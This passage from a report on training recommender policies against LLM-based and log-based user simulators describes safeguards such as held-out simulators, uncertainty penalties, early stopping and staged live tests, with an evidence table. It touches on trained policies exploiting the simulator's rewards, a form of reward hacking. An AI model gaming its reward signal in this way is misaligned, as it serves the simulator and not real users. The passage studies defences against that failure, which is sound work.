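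Their paper reports that penalties on occupancy measures reduced exploitation better than penalties on actions in several settings, including chatbot training, but none of these settings involved a recommender. A further difficulty with an LLM user simulator is that the developer would measure the new policy's states inside the simulator, so if the simulated user never gets bored, boredom will not appear among those states. Defining states by what the user has seen, such as the number of prank screens, avoids relying on the simulated mood.

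### Putting the safeguards together

A developer could combine these results into one procedure. Before training, they would fine-tune the simulator on real behaviour and set aside at least one other simulator, preferably built on a different model and different users' data. They would also change one feature at a time, such as an item's description or its position in the list, and check that the simulated reactions make sense. They would then train the first policy starting from the existing recommender, with a penalty for uncertain rewards and a limit on how far the policy may move from that recommender.

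During training, the developer would save versions of the policy and test each with the held-out simulator. Suppose three successive versions score 6.2, 7.0 and 7.6 with the training simulator, but 5.8, 6.1 and 5.7 with the held-out one. Training should stop, and the second version is the best candidate. The first should also go into the live test, because the simulators may share errors and value to real users may have peaked earlier.

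A small live test can detect serious harm but not slight improvements. If half the users normally return the next day, an experiment needs about 10,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of two percentage points. Detecting a change of half a point takes about 157,000 per group. The developer should therefore begin with a small group to rule out serious harm and expand the test only if the results are acceptable.

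Finally, the developer would refit the simulators on the new sessions and train the recommender again. The developer should include sessions from a few policies that the simulator rated poorly, for the reason Hsu and colleagues give, and keep some users out of the training data so that the held-out simulator stays independent.

No published test of the whole procedure turned up in the search behind these examples. The evidence for its parts comes from different systems:

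| Step | Tests with LLM user simulators | Tests with other simulators or models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on real behaviour | People preferred a writing assistant trained this way | Policies trained on log-based simulators did well live at Taobao and DiDi |
| Use a held-out simulator | It revealed a decline in a customer-service agent but overrated a writing assistant | It missed a shared error at DiDi |
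| Penalise uncertainty | None found | Mixed results on logged data |
| Limit the policy's movement | None found that isolates the effect for recommenders | A limit on actions helped live at Taobao |
| Stop early | None found that tests a stopping rule | Karwowski and colleagues' rule worked in artificial worlds |
| Run a live test | Recommender settings and rule changes, but no policy trained on simulated rewards | Trained policies at Taobao and DiDi |
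| Refit and train again | None found | Dann and colleagues tested a related method on control tasks |
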